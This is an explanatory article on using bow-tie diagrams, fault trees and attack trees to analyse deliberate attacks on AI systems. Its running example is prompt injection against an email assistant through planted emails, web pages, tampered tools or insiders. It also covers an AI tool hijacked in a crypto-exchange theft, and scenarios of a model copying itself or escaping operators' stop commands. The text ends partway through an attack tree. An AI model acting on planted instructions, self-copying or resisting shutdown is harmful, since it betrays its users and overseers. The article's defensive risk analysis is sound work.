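# Bow-tie diagrams and related threat-barrier methods for deliberate attacks on AI systems

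## What a bow-tie diagram shows

A bow-tie diagram is a drawing of one unwanted event, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Bars across the connecting lines mark the controls meant to stop or soften each of them. The lines converge on the event and then fan out, forming the bow-tie shape that gives the diagram its name. Engineers in the chemical industry were using it in the 1970s to think about major accidents. Aviation, mining and healthcare adopted it later, security specialists began using it for cyberattacks, and in the 2020s several groups of researchers have recommended it to companies that build AI.

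People draw a bow-tie diagram mainly to check each path for an effective barrier, whether the path runs from a cause to the event or from the event to the harm.

### An email assistant, part by part

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, sends messages and opens files. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such an assistant, which a user might ask to check the current status of a project, tell regular collaborators about a coming vacation, or reply to an email "with the information the sender is requesting". To write that reply, the assistant has to read someone else's message, work out what that person wants, find it in the mailbox and send it. The language model at the core of the assistant receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell the instructions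 it should follow from the text it should only read. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, intended to make the system follow the outsider's instructions.

In IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, a bow-tie diagram starts with the event of interest in the knot, and the rest is added around it (Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the standard's 2019 text unchanged). The safety literature calls this the "top event", but "central event" is plainer. Here the central event is that the assistant acts on an outsider's planted instruction. The arrival of a hostile email is too early a point to choose, because an unread email has not yet done anything. The theft of data is too late, because it is only one of several things that could follow.

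*Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, defines the event between the two as a loss of control. The hazard is safety engineers' term for what goes out of control, and it is usually something the organisation wants to keep. For example, a refinery needs flammable liquid, and this company wants to keep an assistant that has access to its mail and files.

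The threats are on the left edge of the diagram, each with its own line to the centre. A threat is anything that could bring about the central event. The most obvious one here is a hostile email, in which an outsider writes to the company and includes an instruction to the assistant. A hostile web page is less direct. An incoming message links to a page that contains an instruction, and the assistant reads it when it opens the page to summarise it. A tampered software tool is harder to notice. Assistants often use add-on programs, such as a calendar connector or a document converter, and somebody who alters one of these can insert an instruction into the text it returns. The last threat is an insider, an employee or contractor who places an outsider's text in a shared folder that the assistant consults.

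The company wants at least one preventive barrier on each of these lines, meaning a control between a threat and the central event. Some barriers are ordinary software, such as a filter on incoming mail. Others are written instructions to the model. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents data from a challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant with prompt injections. The organisers' standing instructions included a rule that the model must not send emails because of anything it found in received emails. This may be a weak barrier, since the attacker is trying to steer the same model that has to follow the rule. Taken literally, the rule also forbids the useful task described above, where the sender's text determines what goes into the reply.

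The consequences go on the right. The assistant could mail a customer list to an address the outsider chose. It could write to the finance department in an employee's name and ask it to pay a false invoice. If it has permission to change files as well as open them, it could delete records. The barriers on this side are reactive, which means they act after the central event to prevent harm or reduce it. The rows of the table below follow the diagram from left to right.

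| Place in the drawing | What stands there | Barriers on its line |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge (threat) | Hostile email | Filter that looks for text addressed to an AI system; standing rule against following instructions found in email |
| Left edge (threat) | Hostile web page | List of the websites that the assistant may open |
| Left edge (threat) | Tampered software tool | Review of each tool before installation; automatic check for later changes |
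| Left edge (threat) | Insider | Limits on who may add files to the folders that the assistant reads |
| Centre (central event) | The assistant acts on an outsider's planted instruction | |
| Right edge (consequence) | Data sent out | An employee's approval for every message to an outside address |
| Right edge (consequence) | Payment made | A telephone call to the supplier before the finance department pays |
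| Right edge (consequence) | Records deleted | Backup copies that the assistant cannot reach |

The table leaves out escalation factors, which are conditions or acts that weaken a barrier (CCPS and EI prefer "degradation factor"). For example, approval by an employee works only as long as the employee reads each request. Somebody who clicks through requests all day will sooner or later approve one by reflex, and the barrier will then fail even though it is still on the diagram. An escalation factor appears as a side branch attached to the barrier it weakens, and the branch can have a control of its own. The company might, for instance, require approval only for addresses it has never written to before, so that the requests stay few enough to read. IEC 31010 also leaves room underneath the diagram for management functions such as training and inspection, each linked to the barrier it supports.

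Security analysts usually add the asset to the diagram, meaning anything of value that the company wants to protect, as in *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019). In the example, the assets are the customer data, the money and the records.

### Fault trees, event trees and attack trees

A bow-tie diagram combines two techniques that safety engineers already had, as Pilkington explains in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*. One is for finding the causes of an event, and the other is for finding its consequences. An engineer can join them at the event because both include it.

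A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst identifies the event's immediate causes, then the causes of those, and connects them with logical gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. An event tree works forwards from an event through branching outcomes to its consequences. It splits at each control into one branch where the control works and one where it fails, so each route through the tree is a different possible sequence of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes fault trees as top-down and deductive, and event trees as bottom-up and inductive.

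The left half of a bow-tie is a fault tree without visible gates. CCPS and EI spell out the implied logic. The threats are alternatives, so an OR gate joins them at the central event. Each barrier represents an AND gate, because the path stays open only if something tests the barrier and the barrier fails. In the example, the top line means that a hostile email arrives AND the filter misses it AND the model follows the instruction despite the standing rule. Most readers do not need to see the gates, and the diagram is much easier to read without them.

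This simplification means that a bow-tie cannot show causes that work only in combination, which a fault tree would join with an AND gate. IEC 31010 lists this among the method's limitations. An outsider could split an instruction between an email and a web page so that neither half does anything alone. A bow-tie would show the halves as separate lines, each with its own barriers, but could not show that the attack needs both.

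The right half simplifies an event tree in a similar way. Suppose the assistant has attached the customer list to a message bound for an outside address. A full event tree would show the branch where the employee approves the message and the data leave, as well as the branch where the employee refuses, which ends with a blocked message and perhaps an alert to the security team. The bow-tie keeps only the lines that lead to a consequence. It also omits circumstances that affect the outcome but are not barriers. For a gas leak, CCPS and EI mention wind direction and early or late ignition; for the assistant, the counterpart might be whether the mailbox held anything worth stealing that day. IEC 31010 recommends the bow-tie for situations that are too complicated for a single line from cause to consequence but do not warrant the complexity of the full trees. According to the standard, the full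 trees are often preferable when an analyst wants to calculate probabilities.

Security analysts use attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps, alternative or joint, that would achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularized the idea with the example of a safe, where the goal at the root is to open it. An attacker could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner AND get the owner to say it aloud. Attack trees use the same gates as fault trees, but every leaf is something a person decides to do. The analyst can therefore note what each action costs and whether it needs special equipment, then ask which attackers would be able and willing to do it. For example, Schneier expects that bored graduate students will usually not resort to bribery.

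An attack tree also differs from a bow-tie in scope. If the attacker's goal is to obtain the company's customer list, the tree could have one branch for prompt injection and another for bribing a clerk. A bow-tie drawn around what the assistant does would leave out the bribe, because it doesn't involve the assistant.

### From chemical plants to AI companies

Nobody has established exactly where the bow-tie came from. Pilkington reports a belief that it began as the "butterfly diagram" and evolved from the cause-consequence diagram of the 1970s, which already combined a fault tree and an event tree but ran vertically. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, traces it further back to the barrier thinking of the 1950s, when safety specialists regarded an accident as an unwanted release of energy.

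Several accounts credit David Gill, of the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), with the technique. According to *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a colleague remembered Gill presenting it on a two-week hazard analysis course in 1975. ICI was then learning from the explosion that had killed 28 people the year before at Flixborough, another company's chemical plant in Britain. The earliest known written mention is in course notes from 1979. Pilkington and others connect these notes with a presentation at the University of Queensland in Australia, but according to the IChemE history, they came from ICI's own course and reached staff at the university only in 2007, which probably explains the link to Queensland.

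The oil industry brought the bow-tie into wider use. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that companies understood far too little about the hazards in their own operations. Shell funded research on the problem at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, and Pilkington traces the further development of the bow-tie to that collaboration. An engineer who taught with Gill recalled showing the diagram in 1991 to Shell staff in the Netherlands, who had not seen it before. By the end of the decade, the diagram was common in many other companies.

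IEC 31010 now gives a procedure for drawing a bow-tie diagram and lists it among the techniques for analysing controls, separately from those for identifying risks. CCPS and EI also state explicitly that bow-tie analysis does not identify hazards. A team identifies the hazards by other means, then uses the diagram to check the defences. This is reasonable for a plant with decades of accident records, but harder for a company whose threats may be attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

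Cybersecurity practitioners adopted bow-tie diagrams largely because the people they needed to persuade already knew the method. *Visualizing Cyber Security Risks with Bow-Tie Diagrams* (Bernsmed, Frøystad and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier efforts by the SANS Institute, a security training body, for engineering sites, and by the classification society DNV GL and the US Coast Guard for shipping. Its case study concerns digital communication between ships and the shore, where an attack on data can lead to a collision or a grounding. The paper matches safety terms to security terms so that one diagram can show both accidents and attacks. Most terms have an equivalent ("barrier", for example, corresponds to "control" in security), but "escalation factor" has no exact one. A year later, Meland and colleagues wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence that bow-ties suited security, and ran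 an experiment to collect some.

The fullest early proposal for AI is *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), which reviews other industries' techniques for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. It recommends bow-ties both for undesired actions by a model and for malicious people, and sketches one of each. In the first, the central event is a model copying itself during or just after training. In the second, it is users getting around the limits on how much they may draw from a deployed model, for instance by opening many accounts or stealing other customers' access keys. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example with higher stakes, in which a model provides information on how to make biological weapons. The preventive barriers include filtering the training data, and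 the reactive ones include checking customers' identities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes the bow-tie among the classical tools it adapts to advanced AI.

Most of this is advice about what companies could do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents (systems that pursue goals through several steps with tools and some autonomy) and asked each to complete a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce. The teams' controls often removed some of the autonomy or flexibility that made the product useful, much as the email rule above does. The study's examples of possible entries for the left-hand side are agent errors, tool failures and unexpected behaviour by users. These are causes of accidents, like those the original bow-tie was made for.

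Bow-tie diagrams were developed for causes such as corrosion that do not respond to barriers, but an attacker can adapt to them. An outsider whose email is blocked by a filter can reword it or put the text on a web page instead. He can also send many harmless enquiries, each of which needs a reply and therefore an approval, until the employee approves by reflex. A safety engineer would attribute that escalation factor to fatigue, but here the attacker has caused it deliberately. Meland and colleagues define an escalation factor as a threat aimed at a barrier, which comes close to this, but they also observe that bow-tie diagrams do not represent the people behind the threats. Koessler and Schuett add that companies need to protect some of their finished diagrams very well, because malicious actors could exploit the information in them.

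## Central events and consequences, from one AI product to a whole society

In the email assistant's diagram, the event in the knot is that the assistant acts on an outsider's planted instruction. Suppose the company's data protection officer draws another diagram with "customer data leave the company" in the knot. The false invoice and the deleted records are no longer among the consequences on the right, because no data leave in either case. The left side now includes other threats besides the assistant, such as a bribed clerk or a laptop left on a train. The employee's approval for messages to outside addresses, a reactive barrier in the first diagram, becomes a preventive barrier in the second. The consequences also start later, when fraudsters call customers.

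Both diagrams are correct, and each suits the person who made it. The engineer who maintains the assistant can do nothing about bribed clerks, while the data protection officer has to consider every way data could leave the organization. Both have to define the central event before listing threats or barriers, because a threat belongs on the diagram only if it can cause that event, and a barrier is preventive or reactive only in relation to it.

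### Four central events for AI

Researchers have proposed several central events for AI, some of which are much closer to harming people than others. In the table below, the events about access limits and self-copying come from Koessler and Schuett, the one about biological weapons from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, and the one about losing control of an AI agent from Touzet and colleagues.

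| Central event | What would show that it had happened | What still has to happen before anybody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Users get round access limits | Payment details or access keys that many accounts share | The users put the extra access to harmful use |
| A model copies itself | A second copy on a computer where the developer did not put it | Somebody runs the copy, or it runs itself, and it does damage |
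| A model gives out bioweapon instructions | The text of the conversation | A person obtains the materials, makes the weapon and releases it |
| People lose control of a powerful agent | Unclear until somebody tries to stop the agent | Possibly very little |

The last event, loss of control over an agent, is the most serious and the hardest to place in time. Control could end when the agent first ignores an instruction, when its operators try to shut it down and fail, or at some earlier moment when an attempt would already have failed. These moments could be weeks apart, so a team has to choose one before it can estimate the probability of losing control. The CCPS and EI handbook doesn't help with this choice, because it defines every central event as a loss of control over some hazard. The team could define the event more narrowly, for example as "the operators' command to stop the agent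 has no effect". Cutting the power to the data centre would then be a reactive barrier, and testing the stop command every week would support a preventive one.

A dangerous capability is another poor choice for the knot, because it is not an event. A model may be able to plan the synthesis of a toxin without anyone having used it to do so. Touzet and colleagues class capabilities as sources of risk, which makes capabilities closer to the hazard in a bow-tie. They also observe that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities, and that published scenarios do not usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. Much of this work therefore leaves out the right-hand side of the bow-tie, which runs from the central event to its consequences.

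### How a barrier changes sides

In the bioweapon example, whether a barrier is preventive or reactive can depend on the exact wording of the central event. "The model provides instructions" could mean that the model writes them or that a user receives them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists output filtering as a reactive barrier. An output filter is a program that reads what the model has written and blocks dangerous text before the user sees it. Calling it reactive makes sense if the central event is the model writing the instructions, because the text already exists when the filter runs. If the event is a user receiving the instructions, the same filter acts before the event and is preventive.

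The time at which a barrier operates does not determine which side of the diagram it belongs on. The paper also puts identity checks on the reactive side, although a company normally checks who a customer is before the customer types anything. The check belongs on the path from the dangerous text to the harm because it affects who can read the text, not whether the model writes it.

Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 answers in a month. The company has had 1,000 central events, all contained, if the event is the model writing the answer, but none if it is the user receiving it. Its customers are equally safe either way, because the path from question to weapon runs through the same barriers, but the two figures would look very different in a report to the board. A rule that every line needs two preventive barriers has the same weakness, because a team could comply by moving the event to the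 right on the diagram without adding a barrier.

The earlier event has an advantage against a deliberate attacker, because each blocked answer is treated as evidence that somebody got the model to write something it should have refused, and the security team can study how. With the later event, these cases count as successes of the filter, and the team may never look at them. The drawback of the earlier event is many false alarms from students and novelists, whose questions trip the filter although they intend no harm.

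### Linking one diagram to the next

Central events can cause one another. A model that has copied itself to an outside computer is much harder to shut down, so self-copying is a plausible threat on the left of a diagram about losing control. Koessler and Schuett note in a footnote that a source of risk can have its own sources, so it often makes sense to assess it as a risk in its own right. An analyst can then draw a bow-tie for each event and connect them, using a consequence in one diagram as a threat in the next.

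Risktec's consultancy article *Dress to impress* applies this to aviation security. A national aviation security agency draws a bow-tie for the whole country and passes the risks down to airports and airlines, which assess them in detail. They report their mitigations back to the agency so it can see which risks are being addressed. In Risktec's sample diagram for one airport, the barriers against a bomb on board an aircraft are effective, those against a cyberattack are poor, and those against protesters do more than the airport needs. The airport can therefore move money from barriers against protesters to barriers against cyberattacks. An agency with diagrams from thirty airports could also see whether they all share a weakness, which no airport could learn from its own diagram.

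The email assistant can be linked upwards in the same way. Suppose the company is an insurer, and many other insurers run assistants on the same model.

| Level | Threat | Central event | Consequence | Who runs most of the barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A hostile email | The assistant acts on an outsider's planted instruction | The assistant sends out the customer list | The team that maintains the assistant |
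| Company | The assistant sends out the customer list | Customer data leave the company | The insurer switches the assistant off and falls behind with claims | The insurer's security and legal staff |
| Sector | Several insurers switch their assistants off | Insurers across the country cannot process claims | People wait months for money to repair their homes | The model's developer, the regulator and every insurer |

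A barrier at one level can cause problems at the next. Switching the assistant off is a sensible way for one insurer to contain an attack, but if fifty insurers do it in the same week, claims are no longer processed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* warns that some risk management measures are themselves sources of risk, and linked diagrams are a good way to find such measures. At the sector level, the insurers might need a preventive barrier that nobody would have included in the product's diagram, such as enough staff who can still handle claims by hand.

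#### Barriers that belong to someone else

In the cryptocurrency industry, one firm's central event has already become another firm's threat in real cases. In 2025, attackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. According to Fortune (2026), citing the FBI, they got in through a software developer's laptop at another company, whose platform Bybit relied on. The laptop's security was a barrier on the path to the theft, but Bybit did not own the laptop and probably could not inspect it.

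An earlier theft left more time to react. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes US and Japanese officials as saying that an attacker got into a Japanese wallet-software firm in late March 2024. In late May, the attacker probably used that access to alter a genuine transaction request by an employee of the exchange DMM, which lost $308 million. For about two months, the central event in the software firm's diagram had already happened, while the one in DMM's had not. A warning from the software firm to DMM would have been a reactive barrier in the firm's diagram and a preventive barrier in DMM's. Linking two diagrams is therefore useful only if the people responsible for them talk to each other.

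A company that depends on someone else's barrier should at least name the barrier's owner on the diagram. It can also add its own barrier further along the path, such as checking each large transfer on a separate device that the supplier's software cannot reach. An insurer that rents a model is in a similar position, because the developer trains the model to resist planted instructions and the insurer has to take much of that on trust.

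#### One model under many diagrams

Linked diagrams can also give false comfort. If each of a hundred insurers has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance per year of losing customer data through its assistant, the chance that ten or more lose data in the same year is below one in ten million. But if they all run the same model, and the whole of each insurer's risk comes from a single planted instruction that would work on every copy, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance per year that all hundred lose data together. The expected number of losses is one insurer a year in both cases, and each insurer's own diagram looks the same. Only the sector-level diagram could show the difference, and only if somebody notices that its hundred lines lead back to one model.

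Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes, since insurers give their assistants different tools and permissions. But the second case is closer to what the EU's AI Act means by systemic risk, whose harms can spread rapidly "across the value chain", from a model's developer to the firms that build on it. An analyst should draw the shared model as a threat in its own right at the sector level, with its own line to the centre. (Barriers within one diagram can share weaknesses too.)

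### Whether bow-ties work at any scale

Risktec claims that bow-ties suit security risks "at any scale and with the widest range of consequences". It supports this with an aviation example and a list of the method's strengths, such as being easy to understand, but reports no trial comparing diagrams at different scales with later events. The claim is true in the weak sense that someone can draw a bow-tie for any event, including the end of civilisation, but it is harder to say whether the diagram would be useful.

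An event can cause catastrophic harm and still make a good central event. Koessler and Schuett loosely define a catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The release of an engineered virus is on that scale, but it happens at a particular time, people can list the ways it might come about, and there are barriers on both sides, from controls on laboratory supplies before the release to vaccines after it.

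By contrast, when AI developers cut corners on safety because they are racing one another, it does not happen on a particular day. Koessler and Schuett give this as an important source of structural risk, meaning risk from the interaction of economic, political and social forces. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* defines harm as a negative event "or negative social development", but a bow-tie has a place only for the event. An analyst could pick a threshold, such as the first time a leading developer releases a model that failed its own safety tests, but the race would already be well under way, and preventing that one release would not end it.

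Koessler and Schuett think that fault trees and event trees alone may be too simplistic to give deep insight into catastrophic AI risk, because the causes interact across technology, economics and politics. They still recommend the bow-tie, which is simpler than either, because it is easy to use and concentrates on controls. They also advise companies to combine several techniques. Their recommendation is better than Risktec's and much more modest.

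A bow-tie works at a larger scale only if people can date its central event and someone has the authority to work its barriers. Risktec's example works at the national level because a national agency exists to compare the airports and press for improvements. For AI, Touzet and colleagues say that governments have yet to settle who should model the risks, who should audit the models and how to share the results. Until someone has that job, a sector-level diagram may be accurate but have nobody to act on it.

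### After the central event

Reactive barriers do several different jobs. Detection tells somebody that the event has occurred, containment stops the harm from growing, and recovery puts back what was lost. Detection does nothing by itself. A barrier that is meant to stop harm in progress has to meet a condition on time:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done*

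For the email assistant, the right-hand side of this inequality may be about a second, the time it takes to send a message. An alarm that an analyst reads later comes too late to contain the harm. The employee's approval works because it holds the message until a person has decided, which delays the harm rather than speeding up the response. Delays on large payments have the same effect.

Recovery depends on what the attacker did. The company can restore deleted records from a backup, and if it reports a fraudulent payment quickly enough, the bank may recover some of the money. The company cannot undo the disclosure of a customer list, but warning customers about scam calls and compensating them are still useful barriers because they reduce later harm.

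The theft of model weights is the clearest case of a harm that nobody can undo. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers, train away its refusals and make more copies. The developer has no reliable way to confirm that a thief has deleted every copy. If the central event is "an outsider copies the weights", the barriers on the right of the diagram can only reduce the harm that follows. For example, the developer might warn other companies about what the stolen model can do, or help them patch the software it could attack.

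A better central event here is "an outsider gains access to a computer that can read the weights". Several barriers then fit between the event and the loss, including a limit on how fast data can leave the data centre. At 10 megabytes per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to copy, which may be enough for a security team to notice and cut the connection. A patient attacker could stay under the alarm's threshold, so the limit must be combined with a search for slow leaks. In general, the less reversible the harm, the earlier the central event should be, so that defenders can still act after it.

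Even good barriers on the right-hand side may not be enough for some harms. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five fields combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Developers of advanced AI cannot easily give such guarantees, because they have no blueprint of their models' inner workings.

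### The Binance theft as a company-level bow-tie

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after hijacking one of its AI tools. Binance has published its findings, so we can draw much of the diagram, though nearly everything in it comes from Binance itself. An outside security company is reviewing the investigation.

"The signing service approves a transfer that nobody at Binance authorised" is a better central event than "a private key leaks", because it covers theft with or without the keys. Private keys are the codes that authorise transfers out of an exchange's wallets. They are its most closely guarded secrets, so a security team might well choose a leak as the central event. But the day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence of one. The attackers had instead got a service inside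 the company to sign transfers for them. If that is right, a diagram about leaked keys would not have covered this theft.

The attack took five months. In June, an engineer on the wallet team tried to install a popular AI coding tool and got malware instead. Binance found it, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by then the attackers had learned who he was and who worked with him. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, followed by a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers'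 systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service.

| Barrier | How it performed | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive: replacing an infected computer | Removed the malware in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned | Whether Binance warned the engineer's colleagues |
| Preventive: malware detection | Missed the coding test in September | Whether anyone had suspicions about the interviews |
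| Preventive: limits on the internal AI tool | Did not stop the attackers from using it to reach two more computers | Which tool and model it was, what it had access to, and how the attackers turned it |
| Preventive: permissions for the signing service | Let through a script with stolen credentials | Whether a second person had to approve large transfers |
| Reactive: alarm on large transfers | Worked, after almost $400 million had left | How long the staff took to realise that it was a theft |
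| Reactive: revoking access | Came late, because the staff had to work out procedures during the attack | How much a rehearsed procedure would have saved |
| Reactive: freezing by other platforms | Stopped about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent | How much of this Binance will get back |

The reactive side shows why barriers must act in time. The attackers emptied five internet-connected wallets of one currency within four minutes. The alarm went off, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while Binance was investigating, because Binance could detect the theft but not contain it. Binance then covered the loss from its own funds, and Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that it has replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets. Customers have therefore almost fully recovered, but Binance is still missing the money that other platforms did not freeze.

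#### What the AI tool contributed

The press has not reported how the attackers hijacked the AI tool, and each possible method needs a different barrier. The attackers may have typed requests into the tool from the engineer's computer, under his login. In that case the tool worked as designed, and the missing barrier was a limit on what one employee's session could reach. They may have planted instructions in files that the tool read, which would make this a prompt injection like those against the email assistant. Or they may have altered the tool's own software. Without knowing which they did, nobody outside the investigation can draw the product-level bow-tie that belongs underneath the company's.

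Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element and that no other step required a model. He names an overly broad deployment permission among the conventional weaknesses. His firm sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in the subject, but the published timeline supports his argument. The timeline does not show whether the attackers needed the AI tool or would have reached the two computers another way in a few more days.

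Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, puts more of the blame on AI, specifically on "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from a description. This overstates AI's role. According to the article, the engineer in June clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing other software. He wanted the AI coding tool, but almost any popular program could have served as bait.

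Segal's most useful observation is that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. This is an escalation factor because it weakens the barrier of staff reporting, and the attacker creates it just by using a job interview as the lure. Segal has no information on whether it played a part at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an interview. He also recommends that staff run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards, which would stop this kind of attack even if nobody noticed anything odd.

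#### From the company to the state

The Binance diagram also links to a higher one. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied any role. If the FBI is right, the loss on the right of Binance's diagram is also income on the left of another, whose central event might be "North Korea obtains the money for a new weapon". People outside Binance control the barriers between the theft and that event. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI asked the whole industry to block the stolen funds, and that several platforms replied that they are decentralised and cannot stop anyone's transactions. The thieves, or the launderers they had sold the funds to, moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, starting a new one every 25 seconds. A former deputy director of the FBI thought that about half of it had moved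 so often that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. The analysis firm Chainalysis puts losses from suspected North Korean thefts of cryptocurrency at more than $13 billion since 2021, with the average loss per attack rising from $50 million to $185 million. Binance's reserves can cover a disaster of this size, but its promise to its customers is not a barrier on the higher diagram, where the theft is one of many payments.

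## Identifying attackers and their routes

A bow-tie diagram of the Binance theft could show the attackers' route as a single line labelled "malware on an engineer's computer". The same line would cover an engineer who picks up a common virus from a careless download. Malware detection may well stop that virus, but it did not stop the attackers, who used fake job interviews. The team that fills in the left-hand side of the diagram therefore needs to know who might attack, why, and with what access and resources, but the standard notation has no symbols for this information.

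### What the notation leaves out

Software engineers use misuse case diagrams to show who might attack a system and how. These extend use case diagrams, which link each type of user to the things they do with the system, by adding hostile figures and their actions. Meland and colleagues compare misuse cases with bow-ties and conclude that they complement each other. Misuse cases show attackers and insiders, and can mark the ordinary activities that make a system exploitable, but they leave out consequences and do not separate preventive barriers from reactive ones. Bow-ties show consequences and separate the two kinds of barrier, but they do not show people. The closest element they have is the hazard, which describes the risky environment.

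A misuse case diagram of the email assistant would link an employee to "ask for a summary" and an outsider to "plant an instruction". It would mark "read incoming email" as a vulnerable activity, because the assistant can't work without it. The diagram would also include a figure for the insider, whom Meland and colleagues define as a trusted user who could cause harm intentionally or unintentionally. That includes an employee who saves a supplier's tampered document to the shared folder without knowing what is in it.

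A misuse case diagram can show many hostile activities, while a bow-tie has only one central event. A team could therefore draw the misuse cases first, then move each activity that could cause the central event to the left edge of the bow-tie.

### Who would attack, and why

Potter (2016), in *Practical Threat Modeling*, writes each threat as a sentence in which an actor performs an action on an asset to get an outcome, because of a motive. For the email assistant, one sentence might be "A criminal group emails a planted instruction to the assistant to get the customer list, because fraudsters will pay for it." The action goes on the left edge of the bow-tie and the outcome on the right. The asset, which for Potter is the thing the attacker acts on, is the assistant named in the central event. The bow-tie has no place for the actor or the motive, so the team can keep the full sentences in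 a list beside it instead of drawing a second diagram.

Potter uses the outcome to rule out false threats. For example, anonymous login to a file server that holds only public files is not a threat, because it leads to no harm. He treats the motive as optional and expects it to interest mainly organisations that want to deter attackers. On a bow-tie, the motive can also suggest which consequence an attacker will pursue. Somebody who wants money has little reason to delete records unless he plans to demand a ransom for them.

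Potter sorts attackers into five broad types. The first three columns below follow his descriptions, and the last applies them to an insurer that runs the email assistant.

| Attacker | Resources | Usual motive | What they might want from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation state | Very large, for months or years | Intelligence, military or industrial advantage | Medical details of particular customers |
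| Organised crime | Moderate, for months | Money | A false invoice paid, or a customer list to sell |
| Insider | Whatever access the employer has given | Profit, revenge or ideology | The file on a disputed claim deleted |
| Hacktivist | Limited, for weeks or months | A political cause | Embarrassing emails to publish |
| Script kiddie (a beginner with other people's tools) | Very limited | Curiosity or simple malice | Anything that a copied prompt can make it do |

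These types are a useful start, but they are ten years old and some attackers no longer fit them. If the FBI is right that North Korea robbed Binance, a state had the motive that Potter gives to organised crime. A company might have ruled out nation states because it held no state secrets, but for an exchange that would have been a serious mistake.

The types also rest on the assumption that skill comes with money. Potter calls it nonsensical to imagine a beginner launching a highly sophisticated, expensive attack. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) describes state-linked and criminal groups that use automation and AI agents to find new victims and get past traditional defences. Those groups were already capable, but beginners can use AI agents too. Attackers also use commercial AI services. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*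 (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An analyst should now record an attacker's skill and budget separately, and hesitate to dismiss a threat on the grounds that it requires an expert.

Potter says little about access except in the case of insiders, yet access determines which lines on the diagram an attacker can use. Anyone who knows the company's address can send a hostile email, but tampering with a software tool requires access to that tool. Knowledge also matters, because an outsider who knows which model the company rents can often rent the same one and rehearse the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, includes attackers' knowledge and capabilities as well as their goals.

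#### Cutting the list

Potter prefers to list threats in three or four brainstorming sessions rather than have a computer combine every type of attacker with every action and asset. Five types of attacker, thirty actions and three assets would give 450 combinations, most of them nonsense. The brainstorming sessions usually produce 50 to 200 threats, which the team then reduces to between five and twenty, few enough to print on one page and tape to the wall.

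Much of the reduction comes from merging threats that differ only in the actor. In Potter's example, a nation state, a criminal group and an insider could each flood the same router with traffic, and one entry covers all of them. On a bow-tie, a line needs splitting only if different actors face different barriers. Criminals and hacktivists who send hostile emails face the same filter, so they can share a line. An insider who puts the same text in a shared folder bypasses that filter and needs a separate line.

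### An attack tree for the hostile email

The assistant's bow-tie shows the hostile email as a single line with a filter and a standing rule. An attack tree shows the different routes that this line leaves out. The root of the tree is the central event, which the attacker wants to bring about by email.

- **Goal:** the assistant acts on the planted instruction (AND: the attacker needs all three parts)
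  - Get a message into the mailbox (OR)
    - Send it from a new address (*N*)
    - Take over a supplier's mailbox (AND)
      - Obtain the supplier's password (*P*)
      - Get past the supplier's login code (*L*)
  - Put the instruction where the assistant will read it (OR)
    - In the text of the message (*B*, for body)
    - In an attached document (*D*)
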